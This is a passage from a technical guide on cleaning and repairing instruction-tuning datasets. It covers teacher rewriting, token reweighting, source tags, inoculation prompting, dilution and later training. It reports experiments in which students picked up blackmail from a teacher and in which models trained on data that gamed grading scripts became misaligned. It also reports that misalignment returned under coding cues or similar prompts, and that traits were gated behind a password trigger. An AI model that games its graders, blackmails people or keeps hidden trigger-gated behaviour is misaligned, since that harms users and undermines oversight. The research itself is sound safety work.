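How much rewriting improves the data depends on the model that does it, even when that model is trained on expert edits. Liu and colleagues built the reviser on three different models and trained each on all the experts' edits. On the CoachLM requests, where the original Alpaca scored 48.0%, the version based on LLaMA barely improved the data, reaching 49.3%. The ChatGLM version reached 54.0% and the ChatGLM2 version reached 56.7%.

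Kaur and colleagues' comparison of teachers, mentioned at the start, supports the same point without human edits. They also tested a third teacher, from a different company. The requests came from the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples, and the student was always Mistral-7B.

| Teacher model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 35.2% | 19.6% |
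| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 22.1% | 19.1% |

Both newer teachers roughly doubled the length-controlled win rate, whereas cutting Alpaca from 52,000 examples to these 1,000 had raised it only from 8.6% to 10.1%. GPT-4-Turbo's much higher raw win rate suggests that it taught the student to write longer responses. The two newer teachers were level on these requests, but on a random thousand from ShareGPT, GPT-4-Turbo's responses led 26.0% to 19.8%, so a teacher needs testing on a sample of the actual dataset.

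Replacing decent responses can also help a lot, which makes it hard to tell why a repair worked. If a developer has a strong teacher rewrite 400 bad responses and the model improves, the gain may come from removing the bad responses or just from adding 400 excellent ones. As a control, the developer can have the same teacher rewrite 400 good responses chosen at random and leave the bad ones in place. If that helps as much, rewriting the whole dataset is worth considering.

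### Traits that survive deletion

Deleting the bad examples sometimes changes almost nothing. Google DeepMind published the clearest demonstration in June 2026, as part of the experiment described earlier. Gemini's responses passed on two odd traits, doubt about the date and blackmail, to the model being trained, while responses from the teacher models used for Olmo, an open model, did not.

For each trait, the researchers found a small group of requests that controlled it. For the date, this was the 734 requests where either teacher's response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, it was the 540 where either teacher played a role. When Gemini answered only that group and the Olmo teachers answered everything else, the trait appeared. When the Olmo teachers answered that group and Gemini answered everything else, it disappeared. But when the researchers deleted the group and kept Gemini's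 other responses, the trait stayed at nearly full strength.

The researchers listed seven possible reasons why filters fail, and their experiments count against most of them, at least for these two traits.

| Possible reason | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter and teach the stronger form | Still possible |
| The model infers from the remaining responses a character that would also have the trait | Still possible |
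| Responses transmit the teacher's traits even when the content is unrelated (subliminal learning) | Unlikely, as this needs a student and teacher with the same starting parameters |
| Tuning brings back a complete "Gemini" character from earlier training | Unlikely in a simple form, as different traits behaved differently |
| The requests leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on earlier habits | No, as Gemini's responses produced the traits on Olmo's requests too |
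| Certain requests cause the trait by their presence | No, for the same reason |
| Earlier training fixed the trait permanently | No, as other teachers' responses removed it |

The two remaining explanations call for different remedies. If mild examples cause the trait, a stricter filter should eventually work. If the model is inferring a character, every response from the original teacher is weak evidence of that character, and no filtering threshold will help much. New responses from another teacher help in both cases because, unlike deletion, they show the model how to handle the requests where the trait would otherwise appear.

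A third trait, the model's tendency to express distress after being told repeatedly that it was wrong, was different. It fell when the requests changed but hardly depended on the choice of teacher, so new responses don't fix every problem.

Rosser and Lee found deletion even less effective on ordinary habits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of every question, and telling people their feelings are valid. They then deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that their best tracing methods linked most strongly to each behaviour. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally worked no better than deleting the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting 10% of the dataset did not make the model tell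 people their feelings are valid less often.

Editing the responses failed as well. The researchers stripped every bold marker from the training data, and the trained model used bold just as often. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, which suggests that the model had learned them earlier and that any assistant-like data brought them out. An earlier stage of OLMo 3's training included material much like its instruction-tuning data, and deletion worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a version without that stage.

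Their trained model was rough, giving usable answers only about half the time, against 98% for the published OLMo model. Still, the result is a warning for anyone using a recent base model that was trained on many chatbot conversations. If a fault persists after a thorough clean-up, the cause may lie outside the instruction-tuning data. Giving the base model a few words of an answer to continue, as Rosser and Lee did, can show whether it already had the fault.

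None of these experiments involved sloppy or clipped answers, so it is uncertain how far they apply here. Carelessness from a few contributors should be easier to remove by deletion than a teacher model's habit, because the remaining responses come from other people and give the model careful answers to learn from. If one teacher wrote the whole dataset and is a little vague everywhere, deleting its vaguest responses still leaves the slightly vague ones. Google DeepMind's filters failed in this kind of situation.

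### The costs of rewriting

Generating new responses with a model now costs little. In 2024, Kaur and colleagues spent under $570 to generate 4,000 examples, including the requests, with GPT-4-Turbo, or about 14 cents each. At that price, 400 new responses would cost at most $57. CoachLM revised 1.19 examples a second on one A100 graphics processor, so it would take about 12 hours to revise a dataset of Alpaca's size. Human work is the main expense, and a revising model can reduce but not replace it. At Huawei, people who cleaned examples after CoachLM had revised them each finished nearly 100 a day, up from about 80. After allowing for the staff's growing experience, Liu and colleagues attribute an improvement of 15–20% to CoachLM.

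A more serious problem is that if one teacher rewrites everything, its usual openings and layouts spread through the dataset and make the responses more uniform. Counting the most common openings before and after rewriting will show whether this is happening. Rewriting only the flagged responses limits this and preserves the variety of the good ones. If the originals have useful content, showing them to the teacher also keeps its answers from all sounding alike.

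Rewriting also tends to make responses longer. Reflection-Tuning increased the average Alpaca response from 66 tokens to 377. Some of the short responses were probably already complete, and expanding the answer to a simple addition problem into a paragraph doesn't improve it. The instructions to the teacher model should therefore specify a suitable length for each kind of request and allow the model to return good responses unchanged.

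Finally, rewriting adds the teacher model's own faults to the dataset. In Google DeepMind's experiment, students trained on responses from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 tended to resemble those teachers on the traits tested, so switching teachers replaces one set of habits with another. New responses need the same checks as the old ones, including having a person read a random sample. About 1.3% of CoachLM's outputs weren't valid examples, and the researchers replaced them with the originals, but deleting the example is better when the original is known to be bad.

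### Which repair to use

Whether to delete or rewrite a bad response depends mainly on whether the request is worth keeping and whether the response contains anything of value. Deletion makes more sense when many similar requests would remain, and less when the bad responses are concentrated in one subject. No study has compared the repairs for each type of fault, so the recommendations below are inferences from the evidence above.

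| Fault | Usual repair | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Short response | Have the teacher expand it, with the original in view | Leave it alone if the request needs only a brief answer |
| Junk response | Have the teacher answer the request afresh | Delete instead if similar requests are plentiful |
| Irrelevant response | Restore the right pairing if a script slipped; otherwise answer afresh | Check neighbouring examples for the same slip |
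| False response | Answer afresh from a reliable reference, or delete if nobody can check the answer | Don't show the teacher the false version |
| Garbled response | Recover the original text if it exists; otherwise answer afresh | Delete if the request is damaged too |
| Needless refusal | Answer afresh, or delete | Keep refusals of dangerous requests |
| Request that depends on a missing file or link | Delete | A teacher may invent the missing material |
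| Many bad responses from one contributor | Delete all of that contributor's responses | Answer the requests afresh if they cover a rare subject |
| A teacher model's habit across the dataset | Have a different teacher answer the affected kinds of request | Test the new teacher for habits of its own |

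## Training when bad responses remain in the data

Even a good filter misses some bad responses, and a developer may want to keep flawed ones that contain useful material. How much harm they do then depends on how the developer trains the model. The developer can use a training method that corrects or ignores doubtful material, add labels that tie the bad behaviour to a particular instruction, or counteract the behaviour with extra good data or a later stage of training. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on wrong answers and harmful behaviour, and seldom on sloppy or short responses.

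### Relabelling with RobustFT

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, have the model check its own training data before it trains. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers each request twice, once directly and once by reasoning in stages and criticising its own reasoning.
2. A checker compares the two answers with the training response. If all three agree, the example counts as reliable.
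3. For each remaining request, the model answers again with a few similar reliable examples in its prompt. A reviewing step combines this answer with the reasoned one to make a new response.
4. The method keeps the half of the new responses in which the model was most confident, and trains on these and the reliable examples.

Luo and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the training answers for five tests. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B.

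| Test | Before training | Ordinary training at 30% / 50% / 70% noise | RobustFT at 30% / 50% / 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
| ARC (science) | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| Drop (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
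| FPB (finance) | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

At 70% noise, RobustFT scored 30 points higher on MMLU than ordinary training, but only 2.3 points higher than the model before training. Most of its advantage came from avoiding the damage that ordinary training caused. On the finance test, even a small gain over the original model is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives RobustFT's score as 73.2, below the score before training.

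The checker and the final selection matter most. At 30% noise, removing the checker lowered the MMLU score from 68.2 to 65.3, the model's starting score. Removing the selection instead lowered it to 65.7, and removing the reviewing step lowered it by only 0.2 points.

RobustFT was tested on questions with short answers that are right or wrong, so agreement is easy to define. It is harder to define for open-ended questions, since two good explanations of why a loaf is dense may share hardly a sentence. The checker would also tend to pass a competent short response, because its content agrees with the model's own answer. It tends to flag responses that contradict the model's answer, including those the model could learn the most from. A base model would be particularly unreliable as the checker if it has no settled habit of answering. RobustFT is therefore a reasonable choice for a noisy set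 of factual questions, but it is unproven for general chat data.

### Dropping or down-weighting tokens

Other methods keep the response but change how much each token counts. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, compare the base model with a reference model, which is a copy trained on 10,000 good examples. A token's score is the amount by which its loss falls from one to the other:

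$$\text{score}(y_t) = \ell_{\text{base}}(y_t) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$$

One method ranks the tokens of the whole dataset together and leaves the lowest 40% out of the loss, so a poor response can lose nearly all its tokens while a good one keeps most of them. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, this raised the average over seven tests from 49.9 to 52.0, or to 53.0 when the reference model was updated during cleaning. Dropping 40% of tokens at random gave 49.4. With the updates, the average rose by 2.5 points on an 8B model and 0.9 on Mistral-7B.

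Two of the seven tests accounted for two-thirds of the 3B model's gain. Its MMLU score fell in every round of updating, from 57.3 to 56.2. Pang, Di and colleagues describe this as the poor getting poorer, because where the reference model is weak, it picks worse tokens, and training on these weakens it further. The data was also already clean, since they had kept only the best 50,000 of 300,000 examples. If the 10,000 reference examples contained poor responses, the reference model would learn to predict sloppy phrases and the method would then score those phrases highly, so anyone using it on a contaminated dataset needs a reference set that a person has read.

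Dynamic Fine-Tuning, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), needs no reference model. It multiplies each token's loss by $p$, the probability the model currently gives that token, and treats this weight as a constant when computing the update. The gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\nabla p \qquad\text{and}\qquad -p\,\nabla \log p = -\nabla p$$

Ordinary training multiplies the update for a token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.01 by 100, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning removes that factor. The rationale is that text to which a model assigns a very low probability is often a mistake.

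An unlikely token may also be new knowledge. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that the rule suppresses unlikely tokens whether they are stylistic noise or dense medical content. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, make a similar criticism of existing reweighting methods. Their method adjusts the weighting according to how concentrated the model's predictions are. In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning could beat ordinary training when the examples were too hard for a small dataset, but ordinary training overtook it once there was enough data.

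Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets*. They drop tokens that the model already predicts with more than 95% probability, because it has nothing to learn from them. They also drop tokens that get very little weight in the model's attention calculations and tokens far from the dataset's subject. They report gains of up to 13.7% over ordinary training on maths, code and medicine.

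Dynamic Fine-Tuning and dropping predictable tokens would both probably miss fluent but careless writing. A phrase like "or something like that" is normal English, so its tokens are too probable for Dynamic Fine-Tuning to suppress much. Dropping predictable tokens would remove the end of the phrase but keep its less predictable first word, which does more to set the tone. Token-level methods look more promising for garbled text or a single wrong figure in an otherwise good answer. Nobody seems to have tried them on deliberately careless responses.

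### Tags for the quality of the source

A label tells the model what kind of response it is seeing without changing the response. In an early example, *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, some 6,000 written by GPT-4 and the rest by the weaker GPT-3.5. It put a tag naming the source model before every turn and gave the GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth of the weight in the loss. After training, it always used the GPT-4 tag. The table shows how removing parts of the method affected Llama-2-13B.

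| Training | AlpacaEval (first version) | Average win rate on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and weights | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Tags only | 89.1% | 74.0% |
| Weights only | 79.1% | 60.5% |
| Neither | 78.6% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4 conversations only, neither | 85.8% | 64.5% |

The tags accounted for most of the benefit. Keeping the GPT-3.5 conversations at low weight without tags was worse than deleting them, but with tags the same conversations seemed to help. The 12.8-point average lead over deletion overstates the benefit, because two of the three benchmarks are very small. On AlpacaEval, the largest, the lead was 3.7 points, and none of these win rates corrects for length. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues used the GPT-3.5 tag on the finished model, its performance dropped substantially, so it had learned two standards of answer and could still produce both.

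This approach suits a dataset whose bad responses come from a known contributor, teacher model or period. GPT-3.5's answers were weaker but mostly sound, so the model could still learn facts and language from them. It would learn much less from junk responses, even if they were tagged.

### Asking for the careless answer

An inoculation prompt goes further than a tag by asking for the bad behaviour. Two teams published the idea in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on data that closely resembles a partly contaminated dataset: maths questions with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. The trained model answered unrelated requests in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the trained model reliably answered in French without that instruction.

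Their explanation is that the instruction makes the response less surprising. A Spanish answer to an English question is unlikely, so training has to change the model's general behavior to make it likely. If the prompt includes an instruction to answer in Spanish, the answer is already likely and training needs to change little.

For junk, the instruction could be "Answer carelessly." Suppose the filter in the earlier example has flagged 360 of the 400 junk responses in a set of 2,000, along with 80 good ones. The developer adds the instruction to those 440 requests, so one now reads "Why is my sourdough loaf so dense? Answer carelessly." The response, that bread is tricky and there are loads of reasons, now follows the instruction. Among the 1,560 requests without the instruction, 40 still have junk responses. A model that imitated this data exactly would write junk for 2.6% of ordinary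 requests and 82% of requests for a careless answer.

Deleting the 440 flagged examples would also leave 2.6%, so labelling has no obvious advantage over deletion when the responses are worthless. It also leaves the model with a careless mode that deletion would not create. Labelling makes more sense when a response has sound facts but careless prose, or when the flagged responses are the only examples on a rare subject. Competent short responses are the best candidates, because adding "answer in one paragraph" to their requests turns them into good examples of a request that users make.

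The instruction has to describe the fault. Tan and colleagues found that prompts describing the behaviour worked, while similar-looking prompts that didn't describe it had no effect. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code, but the model still wrote insecure code. By analogy, a model trained on junk responses with the instruction "answer carelessly" might still learn their brevity unless the instruction also asked for a short answer.

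Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, recommend testing several prompts on the model before training and choosing the one that best produces the fault. In four settings, how strongly a prompt produced the fault correlated with how well it later worked in training, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The selection test also failed on a base model, Qwen-2-7B, which didn't follow any of the instructions. Inoculation still worked on that model. After training entirely on code that cheated its tests, it wrote more correct solutions than before with two of the four prompts.

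A developer who can't tell which responses are bad can add the inoculation instruction to all of them. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they added it to clean data, although a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, so it may be less effective over 15 passes through the data.

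Inoculating every example has another drawback when most examples mix good and bad behaviour, because the model never sees the good behaviour without the instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested a remedy in six settings where only 5% of examples were clean. They gave the clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts, repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. Models trained this way showed the unwanted trait less often in response to ordinary prompts and kept more of the wanted trait than models trained with every example inoculated.

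*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also reports better results with stratified inoculation than with plain inoculation. On a sports dataset, Qwen kept 19% of the wanted trait with plain inoculation and 96% with the stratified version. For OLMo, leakage of the unwanted trait was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 both without inoculation and with plain inoculation, but 0.24 with the stratified version. In a chat dataset where 80% of the responses are good, the unlabelled responses already provide the clean examples, so repeating them is probably unnecessary, though varying their prompts may still help.

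Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that mislabelling bad responses as clean substantially increased the leakage, while giving clean responses the inoculation prompt by mistake made little difference. A developer who is unsure about a response should therefore attach the prompt. Deleting every doubtful response would throw away good examples.

The suppressed behaviour can return under some system prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against misalignment on several datasets, then tested them with other system prompts. Misaligned answers came back under the inoculation prompt itself, under innocent prompts of similar form, and even under prompts with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived the behaviour more strongly when the internal states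 they produced were closer to those from the inoculation prompt. After training with "answer carelessly", the obvious prompts to test are "answer carefully", "just a quick answer" and "don't overthink this", since real users might write any of them.

A password can limit which prompts bring out an unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues told the model to show the trait only when a certain password was present, and included clean examples with wrong passwords or none. The model then showed the trait much less with a wrong or missing password than with the right one. A service could strip the password from users' requests before they reach the model.

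### Diluting bad responses with good ones

Adding 6,000 good examples to a set of 2,000 that includes 400 junk responses lowers the share of junk from 20% to 5%, and a model that imitated its training data exactly would write junk a quarter as often. But the bad behaviour may persist in particular contexts instead of fading evenly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and 22.3% with 20%.

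Clarke and colleagues showed in November 2026 that clean data can even strengthen such an effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, some bad and some clean. In the bad examples, the assistant gamed the grading of low-stakes tasks, under a system prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers.

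| Training data | Misaligned, with the inoculation prompt | Misaligned, with the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples only | 6.7% | not separately stated |
| 20% bad | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% bad | 15.7% | 3.7% |

The untrained model's rate was 4.3% under the inoculation prompt. Every dataset had 970 examples, so the 20% mixture contained only about 194 bad ones, yet it did more harm than a dataset of 970 bad examples. Each rate is the highest a run reached during training, averaged over three runs, so the figures are approximate. An unfamiliar prompt resembling the inoculation prompt also produced misaligned answers in about 10% of cases.

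A second experiment rules out the extra training as the cause. A copy of the model, told to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

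Their explanation is a small regression. Let $t$ be how far the model links the trait to the task (continuing lists of numbers) and $g$ how far it links it to the marker (the name). With $n_p$ bad examples and $n_c$ clean ones, training chooses the values that minimise

$$n_p(1 - t - g)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The first term asks the task and the marker together to account for the trait, because every bad example contains both. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push $t$ towards zero. The number $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the bad one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's reluctance to change. A name is a small part of a prompt, so it needs a bigger change to have the same effect, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

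$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary question from Michael contains the marker but not the task, so the trait appears in proportion to $g$. With the researchers' illustrative constants, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 bad examples, $g$ is 3% without clean data, because linking the trait to the task is easier than linking it to the marker. It rises to 63% with 5,000 closely matched clean examples and 76% with 100,000. If the 5,000 clean examples match poorly, with $q = 0.1$, $g$ is 25%.

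The effect depends on several conditions, most of which the formula reflects. The marker must be absent from the clean data. Removing the names reduced the German answers to zero in all nine settings tested. The clean data must also be of a similar kind. In the misalignment experiment, replacing it with Alpaca lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and using maths problems lowered it to 6.0%. The data must also contain enough bad examples, about 500 for Qwen in the German experiment. The formula doesn't explain why 50,000 number lists taught the smaller Gemma model the trait without any clean data. The language-model tests used only these two models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly always trained small add-on modules instead of all the parameters.

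Ordinary junk responses meet few of these conditions. Training on them teaches a model carelessness even without clean data, and no marker sets their requests apart, so adding good answers to similar requests should make the model produce junk less often. The warning applies when something marks the junk, such as a template that one contributor uses or formatting distinctive to one source. A quality tag or an inoculation prompt is a deliberate marker. Good unlabelled examples then provide a contrast that strengthens the link between the marker and carelessness, as intended, but this also makes it more important to test for accidental triggers.

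Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising source-specific templates before mixing datasets, though they haven't tested this. Nobody has tested whether dilution strengthens a marked habit of sloppiness or brevity, or whether the effect occurs in much larger models. A developer can check a finished model by giving it ordinary requests in each source's format and comparing the quality of the answers.

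### Repair by later training

After instruction tuning, most chat models go through preference training, reinforcement learning or both. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either kind of training could teach a model to stop writing junk, provided the scores penalise it.

Reinforcement learning can reward good answers only if the model sometimes writes them. A common method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same request, and the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. If a third of the model's answers are junk, as with the listed-skills model in the 2024 experiment, about 96% of groups of eight will contain both good and junk answers. If 98% are junk, as the collapsed model's win rate suggested, only about 15% of groups will. The listed-skills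 model should therefore be fairly easy to repair, while the collapsed model would learn slowly and might do better with fresh instruction tuning.

Reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model already instruction-tuned on good data. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen-7B reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 21.0% after instruction tuning, 26.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.7% after both in sequence. But the reward came from instruction-tuning data that the paper treats as high quality. A reward drawn from a contaminated dataset would favour the same poor responses that harmed the model during instruction tuning.

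Scores after instruction tuning are also an unreliable guide to results after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) used more than a million processor-hours to train Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on mathematical reasoning with instruction tuning and then GRPO. High scores after instruction tuning were often misleading, and tended to favour simpler or repeated data. The loss on held-out examples and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts were better predictors. They improved the rank correlation with the final scores by up to 0.5.

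In the 2024 study, the win rate kept rising long after held-out loss had begun to worsen. If the *Quagmires* result applies to chat, the checkpoint with the best win rate could be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than an earlier one. *Quagmires* covers only maths and one training method, so a developer should compare both checkpoints and, if resources allow, judge a repaired dataset after the full sequence of training.

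Some evidence suggests that training after instruction tuning leaves much of a model's behavior unchanged. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instruction-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and gave them no later training. These models behaved much like the released ones on most safety-related tests. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task, and a sample of 50,000 real users' prompts. The result surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

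The comparison is a reason not to assume that a habit of needless refusal will disappear on its own. It doesn't show that later training can't change these traits, because Gemini's later stages may not have targeted them. The tests also didn't measure sloppiness or length.

Later training on good data can also leave bad behavior that standard tests miss. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 good conversations, the models could pass those tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. The second stage was instruction tuning, not reinforcement learning, and insecure code is far more distinctive than careless prose, so the result may not carry over to other cases. It is still worth testing a model after any later training with requests that closely resemble the original bad examples, in the same format, to see whether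 the old answers return.
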